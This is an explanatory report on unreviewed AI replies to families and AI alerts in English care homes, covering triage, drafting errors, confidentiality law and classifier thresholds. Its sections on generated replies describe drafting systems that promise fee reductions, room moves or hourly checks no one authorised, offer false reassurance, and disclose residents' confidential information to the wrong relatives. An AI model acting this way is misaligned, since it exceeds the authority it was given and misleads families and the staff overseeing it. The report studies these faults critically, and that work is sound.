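# Unreviewed AI replies and alerts in care homes

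## How care homes use AI to answer families and alert staff

A care home is a regulated residential service for people who need personal or nursing care. Other countries call it a nursing home or a long-term care facility. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Adult social care provider statistics, England* (2026), which uses figures reported by the homes, puts the number of care home residents in England at 359,215 in mid-May 2026. Seven percent of providers did not respond.

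Care homes can use AI software to sort emails from families by urgency and write the replies. Staff can also receive alerts, which are notices that a resident may need attention, from a sensor in the room or from software that scans the care records. A reply or alert is unreviewed if a relative receives it, or staff act on it, before anyone has checked its content.

### Who writes, and who answers

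Relatives and friends write to ask when they can visit, query an invoice, or find out whether a resident's chest infection is improving. Some complain, and a few raise a safeguarding concern, the term used in England for a worry that someone is abusing or neglecting an adult who depends on care. A single email can cover several of these subjects.

An administrator usually answers families' questions about visits and fees, a nurse or senior carer answers those about health, and the registered manager, who runs the home day to day, handles complaints and safeguarding. After office hours this division mostly disappears. At night a home has only a few carers, with a nurse on duty if it is a nursing home and a manager available by phone. The carers are with residents, so nobody is watching the inbox. Arrangements differ between homes, but an email that arrives late on Saturday may well wait until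 Monday. Automatic replies look most attractive at these times, when the fewest people are around to check them.

Little public data exists on messages to care homes, apart from complaints. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Complaints about adult social care rise 22% annually* reports 3,938 complaints and enquiries for 2025-26, and the Ombudsman upheld 77% of the 904 cases it investigated. Those figures also cover councils and home care, and the Ombudsman is the last step in the complaints process, so they are a poor guide to the volume of ordinary messages.

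For that reason, the calculations here and in later sections use an invented home. It has 60 residents and receives 1,500 family messages a month, of which 30 are urgent. That is 50 messages a day, one of them urgent. These numbers are not measurements and were chosen to make the sums easy. At the average English occupancy of 86.1% in May 2026, the home would have about 70 beds.

### The path of a message

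Suppose a daughter writes to this home at 9.40 on a Saturday evening. She asks whether she can take her father out to lunch the next day, and adds that he sounded muddled on the phone and didn't think he had eaten any supper.

The message arrives by email, text, web form or family app, and the software matches the sender to a resident. A wrong match opens the wrong resident's record, so someone needs to keep the contact list current, including what each contact may be told.

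In the next step, triage, the software tries to sort the message by urgency and send it to the right person. It may look for keywords or use a language model to assign a label such as "visit", "fees" or "health". The daughter's email reads like a visit request at first, but its second sentence mentions sudden confusion, which can be a sign of acute illness in an older person. A nurse would want to see that sentence the same night. A person can check the sorting by reading all the incoming messages, or at least those the software has marked as routine.

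The software then searches the home's digital notes, the diary and perhaps the visiting policy for passages that seem relevant, and gives them to the language model with the email. Whoever checks this stage has to confirm that the passages are about the right resident and are up to date. The notes will not mention supper, for example, until the evening carer has typed it up.

The drafting system, software that uses a language model to write replies and updates, produces an answer from this material. A person can check the draft against the email and the record. Reading the draft alone is a much weaker check, because a false reply about whether the father ate can look as polite and plausible as a true one.

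Last, the system sends the reply or holds it for a person to review. Some homes might hold every reply and others none. A home could also use risk-tiered release, in which preset rules send low-risk replies automatically and hold the rest. For instance, it could release answers about visiting hours and hold anything about health. These rules can fail because they usually rely on the label assigned at triage. If the software has filed the daughter's email under "visit", the reply to her goes out automatically, and no one on duty learns that her father was confused.

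### Why fluent text can be false

A language model is a program that predicts text. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program is good at predicting the next fragment of text (a word or part of a word) from the fragments before it. To write a reply, the program calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats these steps until the reply is complete.

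The model cannot observe what happens in the dining room. After the words "Your father had a good", it is likely to write "supper" because people have written many similar sentences. If the retrieved notes show that he refused his meal, the model is much more likely to say so, but this is not certain. If the notes don't mention the meal, a reassuring sentence may still be the most likely one. The same process produces the grammar and warmth whether or not the reply is true, so a reader cannot judge its truth from its tone.

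The University of Oxford's *Oxford summit paves way for ethical AI in social care* lists inaccurate information among the technology's inherent limitations, separately from the harm caused by misuse. Better models and better retrieval make false statements rarer, but the home still faces the same problem when one occurs. The most important errors are material errors, meaning mistakes or omissions that could change what a relative or carer does, or that breach a resident's rights.

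### The path of an alert

An alert is delivered faster than a reply to a family and involves fewer people. For example, when a resident gets out of bed at three in the morning, a pressure mat, motion detector or acoustic monitor registers a change. Software compares the signal with a fixed threshold or the resident's usual pattern, and classifies it as an event or as nothing. If it is an event, the system looks up which resident the sensor is assigned to and sends a notice over the home's network to a carer's handset. The carer acknowledges it, goes to the room and records what she finds. A well-designed system sends the alert to a second handset if nobody acknowledges it on the first.

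Other alerts respond to changes that develop over days. *Exploring the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, from IMPACT, the UK centre for implementing evidence in that field, describes wearable and smart-home devices that generate an alert when a person's behaviour changes, for example when they start using the toilet more often. Software can search written care notes for similar changes, such as a resident drinking less. A nurse has time to look at the evidence behind these alerts before anyone changes the resident's care.

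An alert about a possible fall is too urgent to wait for a supervisor's approval, so staff have to do their checking before and after it is sent. Someone can test the sensor in advance, choose the threshold and confirm that the room on the screen is the one where the resident now sleeps. When an alert fires, the carer who goes to the bedside finds out whether it was real. If the software fails to recognise a fall, no alert prompts a visit, and staff discover the fall on their next round or when somebody hears a call for help.

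An alert that depends on wifi may also fail to reach a carer in a dead spot, even if the sensor is good. In DHSC's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026), 70% of residential providers said they had equipment that let devices connect to the internet from every part of their homes, while 14% did not have it and 10% were unsure.

### Checking before, checking afterwards, and not checking

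A home can have a person read every reply before it is sent. This is the only arrangement that can stop a material error from reaching the family. If each check takes one minute, the illustrative home needs 25 hours a month to check its 1,500 messages, and someone must be available to do it even at 9.40 on a Saturday evening.

A home can instead send replies unreviewed and read a sample afterwards. This takes far less staff time and shows a manager what kinds of mistake the system tends to make. But by then the relative has read the reply and perhaps acted on it, so the home can only send a correction. Samples also miss rare things. If the manager reads a random 5% of the month's messages, or 75, the sample will contain on average one or two of the 30 urgent ones, and in about one month in five it will contain none.

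If nobody checks the AI's replies, the home learns of an error only when a relative notices it and writes back. This works tolerably for a wrong visiting time but badly for a false statement that a resident is well, because a reassured relative has no reason to ask again.

These arrangements apply to each stage separately. A manager may approve every outgoing draft but never check how the software ranked the queue, which leaves the triage without human review.

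### Measuring a system that flags things

Triage software and fall sensors both sort incoming cases into those that need attention and those that do not. Three measures describe how well they do this.

Suppose the triage software in the illustrative home flags 24 of the month's 30 urgent messages and wrongly flags 147 of the 1,470 non-urgent ones.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of truly urgent messages that the system flags: 24 out of 30, or 80%. The other six sit in the routine pile.
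- **Specificity** is the share of non-urgent messages that it correctly leaves alone: 1,323 out of 1,470, or 90%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flags that turn out to be real: 24 out of 171, or 14%.

The system is right about nine in ten harmless messages but still produces six false flags for every true one, because harmless messages are so common. If 150 of the 1,500 messages were urgent, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 120 true flags and 135 false ones, and the positive predictive value would rise to 47% with no change in the software. A product's results in a busy hospital may therefore not hold in a care home where urgent messages or falls are rarer.

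A single accuracy figure is misleading here. Software that never flagged a message would be right about 1,470 out of 1,500, which is 98% accuracy, but it would miss every urgent message.

### How far adoption has gone

AI can only use digital records to write replies, and most care providers in England now keep them. DHSC estimated that 83.7% of registered provider locations had a digital social care record in March 2026, up from 76.8% a year earlier, and that these records covered 92.0% of people receiving care. The estimates rely on data reported by providers, including home care agencies as well as care homes, and don't measure how many use AI to write replies.

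Of the 1,085 providers that answered DHSC's technology survey in February and March 2025, 43% used monitoring equipment with sensors and 35% used personal alarms. Only 20% of providers with ten or fewer people in their care had such sensors, compared with 57% of the largest providers. The survey was voluntary, a third of respondents were residential, and DHSC warns against using the results to plan for the whole sector. The survey had no category for AI, so its results don't show how many of those sensors rely on machine learning.

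There is even less evidence on AI that handles messages. The Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford reports that chatbots were already generating care plans and meeting notes by February 2024, when it brought together thirty organisations and individuals. The Centre for Care's *AI in care* (2025) also mentions chatbots that triage requests for support, and *Artificial intelligence in health and social care*, from England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission, lists chatbots that answer questions among current uses. These uses are close to what a home would need for replying to relatives, but none of these sources gives a count of homes that use AI to do so. In *Clear the fog*, a blog post for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, Lobont (2026) finds that many products are on the market but that how, or whether, providers use them is poorly understood. He also points out that most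 providers are small and lack the back-office staff to vet what they buy.

The Oxford institute published the most recent report on practice in October 2026, with Serene Care, the Digital Care Hub and the charity Care England. It is based on a survey of 26 care leaders. Most of them use AI daily and feel somewhat or very confident with it, despite little formal training (Lepone, 2026, *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds*). Their greatest difficulty was uncertainty about what the rules on AI require, and many had written their own policies. They also described the new task of checking AI output for accuracy, completeness and bias.

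The survey's 26 respondents are too few to represent the sector, and daily use of AI could mean anything from rewording a rota notice to answering a worried son. The survey is better evidence of the problems early users encounter. It is part of a larger qualitative study, and findings from 20 interviews are due later in 2026, according to Dementia Community's *Report documenting care leaders’ experiences of using AI published*. *Emerging AI Issues and Trends in Adult Social Care Insights Report* (2026), from the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), raises similar concerns about accuracy and professional accountability.

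These tools appeal to care homes because they could save staff time. DHSC's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), which announced national guidance that November, cites a pilot at Swindon Borough Council in which an AI tool cut administrative time by 63%. The pilot involved social workers writing up assessments, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much time a home would save on family messages.

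Preliminary searches found no published count of the harm that unreviewed messages have caused in care homes. Such a count would be hard to make because a relative who complains about a wrong or late answer may not know that software wrote it, and a home that does not record which replies went out without review could not identify them later.

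## How generated replies to families go wrong

There is no count of harm from care homes, so the best evidence on errors in AI-written replies comes from American hospitals and clinics, where software drafts answers to patients' messages and a clinician decides whether to use them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found 23 studies of such drafts in an April 2025 search. Sixteen tested drafts outside live clinical work. The other seven all studied a drafting tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 inside Epic, an American electronic health record. Raters mostly judged the drafts about as informative as clinicians' own replies, and more empathetic. But none of the studies involved patients who had received an AI-written reply.

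These studies can show what kinds of mistakes appear in drafts, and roughly how often they occur in tests, but not how they affect readers. The studies also deal mostly with patients writing about themselves. People who write to a care home are usually asking about someone else, and often want to know what happened on a particular day, which an AI system can't work out from general medical knowledge.

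### Invented details

When the care notes don't answer a family's question, a model can make up an answer. For example, a son asks how his mother's afternoon went and gets a reply that she enjoyed the singing in the lounge. The notes for that day contain only two entries, about her tablets and a bath. The reply is plausible because the home holds a singalong on Thursdays, but nobody recorded whether she went.

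An invented detail in a reply often does little damage. The son mentions on the phone the singing he read about, his mother says she spent the afternoon in bed, and he trusts the next update a bit less. But if the invented detail is about a meal, a painkiller or a visit from the GP, it may be the reason he decides not to ring the home that night.

Invented facts seem to be rarer than other faults. Among the studies Hu and colleagues reviewed, a dermatology team found none in GPT-3.5's answers to 31 patient messages, and a vascular surgery team found one in a 40-question test of the same model. A model is more likely to invent an answer about what a resident had for lunch, because its training text covers skin conditions at length but doesn't include that resident's meals.

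For *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), two primary-care doctors at Ohio State University read 201 generated replies to real patient messages. Epic's tool, then running on GPT-3.5, had written the replies during a pilot in 2023 and 2024. The doctors found only strengths in 53 replies (26%), only faults in 55 (27%), and both in the other 93. Twenty-one replies, about one in ten, contained information that at least one doctor marked as wrong.

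The share is likely to differ in a care home, because the team picked the messages for variety, the model is now old, and it had very little of the patient's record. For most messages it had only a preferred name, a pharmacy, age, allergies and future appointments.

### Wrong or outdated records

On Tuesday a speech and language therapist decides that a resident who has begun to cough at meals should have only thickened drinks. On Wednesday his daughter asks what she can bring. The care plan still lists ordinary drinks, so the generated reply suggests orange juice, which he could choke on.

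The model has reproduced the care plan correctly, so comparing the reply with the plan won't reveal the error, though it would reveal an invented detail. To catch this error, a reviewer has to know about Tuesday's visit.

AI is starting to write some care notes, which have always contained mistakes. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* covers 14 German long-term care facilities that began using a speech assistant routinely. Average documentation time fell from about 54 minutes to about 39. Staff spent less time writing and slightly more time reviewing entries and looking things up.

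The most detailed evidence on what AI-written care notes contain comes from Austrian nursing homes. Koeszegi (2026) describes a 15-month project in which 24 care workers and 19 residents helped develop a system that records a carer's conversation with a resident and writes notes from it. *Prototype of a Care Documentation Support System Using Audio Recordings* (2024) describes what appears to be an early version, which used speech recognition to transcribe the audio and a language model to summarise the transcript. The team tested it on four acted scenes with a training manikin.

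The team later made 40 recordings of real care. All the summaries contained information useful for care notes, but also content that was inaccurate or didn't belong there. Koeszegi reports those two faults together, so the finding gives no error rate. The study also identifies incorrect inferences as a particular problem of systems built on language models.

*From Generic to Personalized* describes another residential care system, where facts about the care workers themselves ended up in the reports. Giving the software a profile of the care worker reduced this, but those reports scored lower in the evaluation.

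An error in the care notes could reach a family through a generated reply. For example, a carer might mention during a resident's morning wash that her own back has hurt all week. If the software attributes the remark to the resident, the notes will record that he has back pain, and when his daughter asks how he is, the reply will mention his bad back. The reply will be wrong even though the drafting system copied the notes accurately.

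### The wrong resident

Two unrelated residents, Jean Carter and Joan Carter, live in the same home. Joan's niece writes to ask whether her aunt's cough is better. The software matches the email to Jean and sends the niece an accurate account of Jean's week, including a urine infection. The niece is now misinformed about her aunt, and the home has disclosed another resident's illness to a stranger.

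The system can match a relative's email to the wrong resident's notes before the language model starts writing, and the model can check the match only if the email gives the resident's full name. Likely causes are similar names, a contact with two relatives in the home, and a contact list that nobody has updated since a room got a new resident. Patient portals avoid much of this because each account belongs to one patient, while an ordinary email inbox doesn't link messages to a particular resident.

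### Omissions

The daughter who wrote on Saturday evening about Sunday lunch and her father's confusion might get an accurate reply that confirms the visiting hours and wishes them a pleasant meal but doesn't mention his confusion. The search can also cause omissions. If it returns the entries on meals and sleep but misses the one about a fall at six in the morning, the model cannot report the fall.

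Lee and colleagues found that the most common fault in the drafts' information was failing to answer the question. For 58 of the 201 replies, at least one doctor judged that the reply did not address what the patient needed to know. One patient asked about donating a kidney, and the reply contained information relevant to donating blood.

The doctors found fault with the information in 33 of 62 replies to clerical messages (53%), compared with 56 of 139 replies to all other messages (40%). Clerical messages were requests about paperwork, letters, medication and test results, so the category covers more than simple questions such as those about visiting hours. Still, a home that plans to send administrative replies automatically shouldn't assume that they are easier to get right.

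Software can also lose information by softening it. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this on social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. Rickman made a male and a female version of each description, identical except for words such as "Mrs" and "she", and had four models summarise both. The summaries from Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference between men and women. Those from Google's Gemma, released in the same year, focused more on physical and mental health when the person was a man and more often played down women's needs. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* gives an example in which Gemma kept the objective language about cognitive decline and fracture risk for the man but recast the same facts as emotional sensitivity and anxiety for the woman.

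Rickman studied summaries for professionals, and the Gemma model was small and dated from 2024, so nobody knows how often this happens in replies to families. If it does, a son who asks about his mother might learn that she has been anxious but not that she is at risk of breaking a hip. A manager reading that one reply would probably see nothing odd. Rickman could detect the pattern only by comparing hundreds of matched pairs.

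### False reassurance

A wife writes that her husband's lower leg looked red and felt hot when she visited. The reply thanks her, explains that swollen legs often redden in older people, suggests resting the leg on a stool and invites her to get in touch if it gets worse. This is reasonable as general information, but the leg may be infected and a nurse needs to look at it today. The wife now believes the home has dealt with the matter.

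Chen, Guevara and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 2023 experiment at a Boston hospital, described in *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (2024). GPT-4 wrote 100 fictional case histories of cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom, and an oncologist edited them for realism. GPT-4 also drafted an answer to each question. Six cancer doctors first answered messages themselves, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

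The doctors' own answers averaged 34 words, while the drafts averaged 169. The drafts were more likely to contain explanation, advice on self-care and a plan in case things got worse. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in or to state what the doctor would do next.

The doctors also judged what could happen if a patient received the draft unedited. They saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a risk of death in one (0.6%). Hu and colleagues give the severe-harm figure as 7% of replies, but two doctors rated 56 of the 100 drafts, so the 11 ratings could come from as few as six drafts. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was, and fewer were harmful because they got medical facts wrong. The patients were fictional and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

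In the experiment, the drafts also changed what the doctors wrote. Their edited replies averaged 160 words, and the content was much closer to the drafts than to the doctors' own earlier answers. Working alone, the doctors had agreed very little on what a reply should contain, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.10 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). With the drafts, the average rose to 0.52.

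Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have adopted the model's assessment instead of just using the draft to phrase their own. In a care home, a nurse editing a draft could therefore leave in reassurance she would never have offered herself, as well as any errors she overlooks.

A nurse answering the wife's email might well start by asking which leg it was and whether her husband felt feverish. AI drafts seldom contain such questions. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (January 2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies to primary-care messages in a rural American hospital system. They used software to estimate what share of replies contained each kind of content. The figures are averages across three small models that a hospital can run on its own computers.

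| Content of the reply | Clinicians | Models with a basic prompt | Same models after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% | 31% |
| Care coordination, such as a promise to get in touch | 45% | 78% | 83% |

Drafts generated with a basic prompt included explanations and plans far more often than clinicians' replies did, and almost never included questions. Extra training based on these kinds of content largely corrected this. Some of the clinicians used the same list to guide their replies, so everyday replies may contain fewer questions than the table suggests.

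### Promises nobody authorised

Even after the extra training, the generated replies contained more care coordination than clinicians' replies did. A sentence like "We'll reach out after we receive the results" is harmless if a clinician reads it before it is sent, because she then knows to get in touch. If nobody reads it, the patient expects a call that no one plans to make.

Families often ask care homes for things that a generated reply may promise without the home's agreement. A daughter asks whether the home will waive part of the fee for the week her father spent in hospital, and the reply says the next invoice will include the reduction. A son asks whether his mother could have a room on the ground floor, and the reply says yes. A husband worried about falls reads that staff will check on his wife every hour overnight, so he stops phoning at bedtime. The manager has not agreed to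 the discount or the room, and the night staff do not know about the hourly checks.

Polite service messages often contain agreement, so a model is likely to generate it in reply to a family's request. The text of the request doesn't show who has the power to grant it. The retrieved passages may include the home's fee policy, but a policy that allows the manager to reduce a bill doesn't mean the manager has decided to reduce this family's bill.

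Lee and colleagues saw the same fault in a clinic. A draft reply agreed to a patient's request for a specific blood test, although the doctor would first have needed to ask more about the problem. At least one reviewer marked 32 of the 201 replies as having wrong information or assumptions about how the clinic worked. Whether a care home must honour such a promise is a legal question, but the family will expect it to.

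### Wording that hurts

A resident dies on Friday night. On Monday morning, the family app sends his daughter its weekly update, which says that Dad has had a lovely week and enjoyed the quiz. The software generated the message from notes made before Friday, and nobody had changed his status in the app. When she later emails to ask when she can collect his clothes, the reply opens with "Great to hear from you!"

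Empathy is among the most consistent strengths of AI replies in the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, but the warmth can be misplaced. Lee and colleagues counted openings such as "It's great to hear that" among the strengths of the drafts, and in most messages they are. The drafts did less well when a patient's message expressed emotion. The doctors recorded an inadequate response to the emotion, or none, in 17 of the 201 replies and a good one in only nine.

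Angry messages are difficult too. One of the reviewed studies had GPT-3.5 answer 50 negative messages from patients. The model's replies were about three times as long as the clinicians' and differed in how they related to the patient and in the next steps they recommended. Better prompts helped only partly, and the researchers warned that such drafts could escalate an emotional conversation. A son who has complained that his mother was left in wet sheets may take four paragraphs of sympathy as an attempt to avoid the subject.

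How kind a message seems also depends on who the reader thinks wrote it. In a urology study from the same review, volunteers rated replies labelled as human more empathetic than those labelled as a chatbot's. No study has tested this with bereaved relatives, but a condolence message that turns out to be automatic could hurt more than a clumsy one from a carer who knew the resident.

### Disclosure to the wrong person

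A reply can be accurate, complete and kind and still share information that the home had no right to share. In England, information about a resident's health is confidential, and a home needs a lawful basis for sharing it, even with a husband or daughter. Being "next of kin" does not give a relative a general right to it. What the home may tell a relative depends on the resident's wishes, her capacity to decide, any formal authority the relative holds and whether there is a safeguarding concern.

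A resident who can decide for herself chooses what each person is told. She may let her daughter know everything, her son know about visits and fees, and her sister know nothing. She can also change her mind or make an exception. For example, a woman just diagnosed with cancer may ask the nurse not to tell her children yet, and that request overrides a general consent form from the day she moved in.

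Many residents have dementia, but a diagnosis does not determine whether someone can make a decision. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that an adult has capacity unless there is evidence otherwise. Staff have to consider the particular decision when it arises. They ask whether the resident, with whatever help they need, can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it up and communicate a choice. A resident may be unable to manage her savings but able to decide that she doesn't want her son to know about her incontinence.

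If she lacks capacity for that decision, staff must act in her best interests. They must take account of her past and present wishes and, where practicable, consult the people who care for her. That will often mean telling a close and involved relative how she is, but someone still has to decide how much to tell and to whom.

A lasting power of attorney is a document in which a person appoints someone to make decisions for her. England and Wales have two kinds, and an attorney can use either only after the Office of the Public Guardian has registered it. An attorney for health and welfare can act only when the resident lacks capacity for the decision in question. An attorney for property and financial affairs can discuss the bill, even while the resident still has capacity if she allows it, but this role does not generally give access to her care notes. An email that begins "I have Mum's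 power of attorney" therefore doesn't establish, among other things, which kind it is or whether another attorney has to agree.

American federal privacy rules are more permissive about sharing information with families. A health provider may generally share information relevant to a relative's involvement in a patient's care if the patient agrees or has had the chance to object, so someone still has to know whether the patient objected.

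Safeguarding concerns can make it unsafe to share information that an approved contact would usually receive. For example, a carer notices bruises on a resident's arm after her son's visits, and the manager reports the concern to the council. The son, an approved contact, emails to ask whether anyone has mentioned his mother's arm. A drafting system that searches the notes could send him a summary of the bruising and the referral. He would know that the home suspects him, which could put his mother at risk and damage the council's enquiry. If a resident has moved in to escape a violent husband, even confirming that she lives there could be dangerous.

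An email address identifies an account, which a couple may share or a grandson may manage. Even when the right person is typing, the address doesn't show what the resident wants, whether she has capacity or what the manager reported to the council that morning. A home can prevent many mistakes by keeping a good list of permissions, but it has to update the list whenever the facts change. The software also has to apply the list to every sentence of a reply, because a single care note may cover lunch, a urine infection and something the resident said in confidence.

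The closest experiment concerns teenagers, who have some rights under American law to keep medical information from their parents. A Stanford team led by Gabriel Tse had a language model write replies to 300 messages that patients aged 12 to 17, or adults acting for them, had sent through the portal of a children's health system. Hu and colleagues identify the model as GPT-4 and note that it had access to problem lists, medications and test results.

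According to Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024), parents or other proxies sent 213 of the messages (71%), and the content of another 52 did not reveal the sender. Healio reports that teenagers sent 25 (12%), but that percentage and the other two counts imply 35. The model correctly identified the proxy in 76% of the proxies' messages and missed about 51. Two replies, less than 1% of the total, gave caregivers confidential information they had not asked for, but Tse told Healio that this becomes a major issue for health systems handling thousands of messages a week.

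In the illustrative home, almost every message comes from someone other than the resident, so the 213 proxy messages are the better comparison. Two breaches in 213 would mean about 14 a month among the home's 1,500 messages. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.4%, or about two to fifty breaches a month. Privacy rules for teenagers also differ from those for adults in care, so even that range is only a rough guide to scale.

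Software can identify who is writing more reliably when that is its only task. *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access* (Liang, Vedak and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on messages from teenagers' accounts. Guardians directly use an estimated 64% to 76% of such accounts. HealthDay's *AI Can Identify Guardian Authorship of Messages in Teen Patient Portal* (2024) reports that the model was right more than 95% of the time, both when it labelled a message as written by a guardian and when it labelled one as not. Relatives also write from adults' accounts. *Care Partner Engagement in Secure Messaging*, a study of patients with diabetes, used software that searches for phrases such as "I am writing on behalf of" to find relatives who had never registered as proxies.

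This helps a care home less than it might seem to, because staff usually know that a relative is writing. They need to find out whether that relative is allowed to have a particular piece of information, and the wording of an email rarely shows this.

Relatives also tell staff things in confidence. *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access* points out that when several people have access to one record, information can leak in both directions, and something a caregiver tells a clinician may reach the patient. A daughter might tell a nurse in confidence that she can no longer cope with her father's temper. If the nurse writes this down, it could appear in a generated reply to the daughter's brother, or in an update that someone reads aloud to her father.

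### What better models can fix

Drafts have improved since the GPT-3.5 pilot. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, October 2026) used 51 messages from radiotherapy patients at the Mayo Clinic to compare Epic's drafts with those from two systems that the clinic runs itself. The clinic's systems were built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025, and searched the hospital record and a radiotherapy database for relevant facts before drafting. Six clinicians, who did not know which system had produced which draft, rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, compared with 4.27 for the GPT-4.1 system and 4.39 for the Gemini system. The clinicians thought that about 70% of the drafts from the clinic's own systems needed no editing, compared with 28% of Epic's.

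The gains were largest in completeness and empathy and smaller in correctness, and raters agreed least about whether a draft was correct. Cao and colleagues note that they did not establish clinical safety. They also excluded kinds of messages that would make up much of a care home's inbox: simple administrative requests, questions that depended on live information, and messages that referred to earlier correspondence unavailable to the models.

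Seegmiller and colleagues measured how closely a draft matched the reply a particular clinician wanted to send, and found a more modest result. The best systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have saved about a quarter of the editing. Another clinician's reply would have saved roughly the same amount, so part of the remaining editing reflects differences between clinicians and would persist even with a perfect model.

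These tests suggest that better models with good access to the record will invent less, overlook fewer questions and use a more suitable tone. The gender difference that Rickman found depends on the model, so a buyer can test for it. Unauthorised promises should become rarer if the software has clear instructions about what it may not agree to, though Seegmiller and colleagues' results suggest that they are hard to prevent.

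No model can correct a care plan from the plan alone if nobody has entered a recent change. If a resident has died but the home's system still lists him, the model can't tell that he should be left out of the weekly update. A very capable model might notice that an email doesn't fit a resident's notes and hold the reply, but it can't tell from the sender's address that a resident asked the nurse that morning to keep her diagnosis private.

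Giving the model wider access to the record can make disclosure more likely. Lee and colleagues thought some of the faults they saw would disappear if the model could read clinic notes and earlier messages. In a care home, the same access could also let the model include the note about the bruised arm in a reply to the son. The home can exclude safeguarding notes from the search, but if the resident's daughter, who has done nothing wrong, then asks about the bruise, she may get a reply saying that staff have recorded nothing unusual.

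## How urgent messages are missed

The errors described so far are in the text of a reply. Even when the reply is accurate and kind, a home can fail a resident if its software files an urgent email as routine, because the nurse who should have acted on the email that evening never sees it.

### How software assigns urgency

The simplest triage software flags any message that contains a keyword from a list, such as "fall", "chest pain" or "confused". Staff can see from the list exactly why the software flagged a message. But this list would miss the email from the daughter who wrote on Saturday evening that her father sounded "muddled". It would also flag an email from a son asking whether the fees will fall in April.

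To build a trained classifier, people label a large number of old messages as urgent or not, and a computer works out which words and phrases tend to appear in the urgent ones. The classifier then gives each new message a score, for example between 0 and 1. A home with 30 urgent messages a month would need years to collect enough examples, so it would probably buy a classifier trained on messages from hospital or GP patients. *OPTIC* (2025) describes a way to reduce the labelling work, in which GPT-4 labels the messages as administrative or clinical and a smaller model is trained on those labels.

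A general language model can label messages by urgency without this training, using written definitions of each level and perhaps a few worked examples. It is more likely than a keyword list to connect "muddled" with confusion. However, it may return only the label, with no score for anyone to adjust. The home can rewrite the instructions, but it has to test how many more messages the new wording flags.

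Software can also rank messages instead of labelling them. In *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), a language model compares two patients' messages and decides which patient a doctor should see first. Repeated comparisons can sort a whole inbox. An urgent message near the bottom will be missed unless somebody reads that far.

### Choosing the threshold

A classifier flags a message when the message's score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. Suppose the Saturday email scores 0.35, because most of it is about lunch. If the threshold is 0.5, the email goes into the routine pile. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would send it to a nurse, along with every harmless email that scores between 0.3 and 0.5.

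Suppose the illustrative home's software has 90% sensitivity instead of the 80% in the earlier example, with the same 90% specificity. It catches 27 of the month's 30 urgent messages and misses 3. It still raises 147 false flags, so 27 of its 174 flags (about 16%) are for urgent messages. Staff receive about six flags a day, typically including one for an urgent message.

The staff see all 147 false flags but none of the misses, so any complaints they make to the supplier will be about false flags. The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, but that causes more misses. The home can't just set the threshold as low as possible either, because too many flags make staff slower to respond.

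### Urgent messages that look routine

Software that gives each email a single label may label the Saturday email "visit" instead of "health", because most of the words are about a visit. It can avoid this by classifying each sentence separately and routing the email according to the most urgent one.

Relatives may also play down what they have seen, especially if they fear being a nuisance. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects the recommendations of ChatGPT Health, a feature that OpenAI launched for the public in January 2026. They gave it case descriptions written by clinicians, half of which included a remark from family or friends that minimised the symptoms. In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two urgency levels, the recommendation shifted in 13% of responses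 with such a remark and 3% of those without. Only about half of the shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all the shifted recommendations stayed within the range the doctors accepted. In clear-cut cases the remarks had no significant effect. So a relative who writes "it's probably nothing" might cause software to classify a borderline email as routine, but the remark seems less likely to make it miss an obvious emergency.

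Some worries are urgent only because of the resident's history. For example, a son mentions in an email that his mother bumped her head on the wardrobe yesterday and seems fine. She takes a blood thinner, which raises the risk of bleeding inside the skull, so she needs a medical assessment today. The son doesn't mention the tablets because he assumes the home knows about them. Software that scans only his email can't identify it as urgent.

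Connecting the software to the care record would help if it finds the right resident and the record is current. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* (Gleason, Kidu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system for 6,941 dementia-related messages from older American patients' accounts, some written by relatives. GPT-4.1 flagged messages as critical, and people who tried the system asked for more information about each patient so that they could judge the flags. The situation is close to a care home's, but the researchers did not measure accuracy, so the study doesn't show how many urgent messages the model would miss.

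If a granddaughter sends a photograph of a blackened heel with the words "Is this normal?", text-only software receives only the question, which seems harmless on its own. A voice note may reach the software as an attachment with no text, or as a transcript with the crucial word wrong.

English keywords won't match an email in Polish or Punjabi. Translation software helps but can mistranslate idioms. A Polish son might write that his mother "leje się przez ręce", which literally means that she is pouring through his hands, to say that she is limp with weakness.

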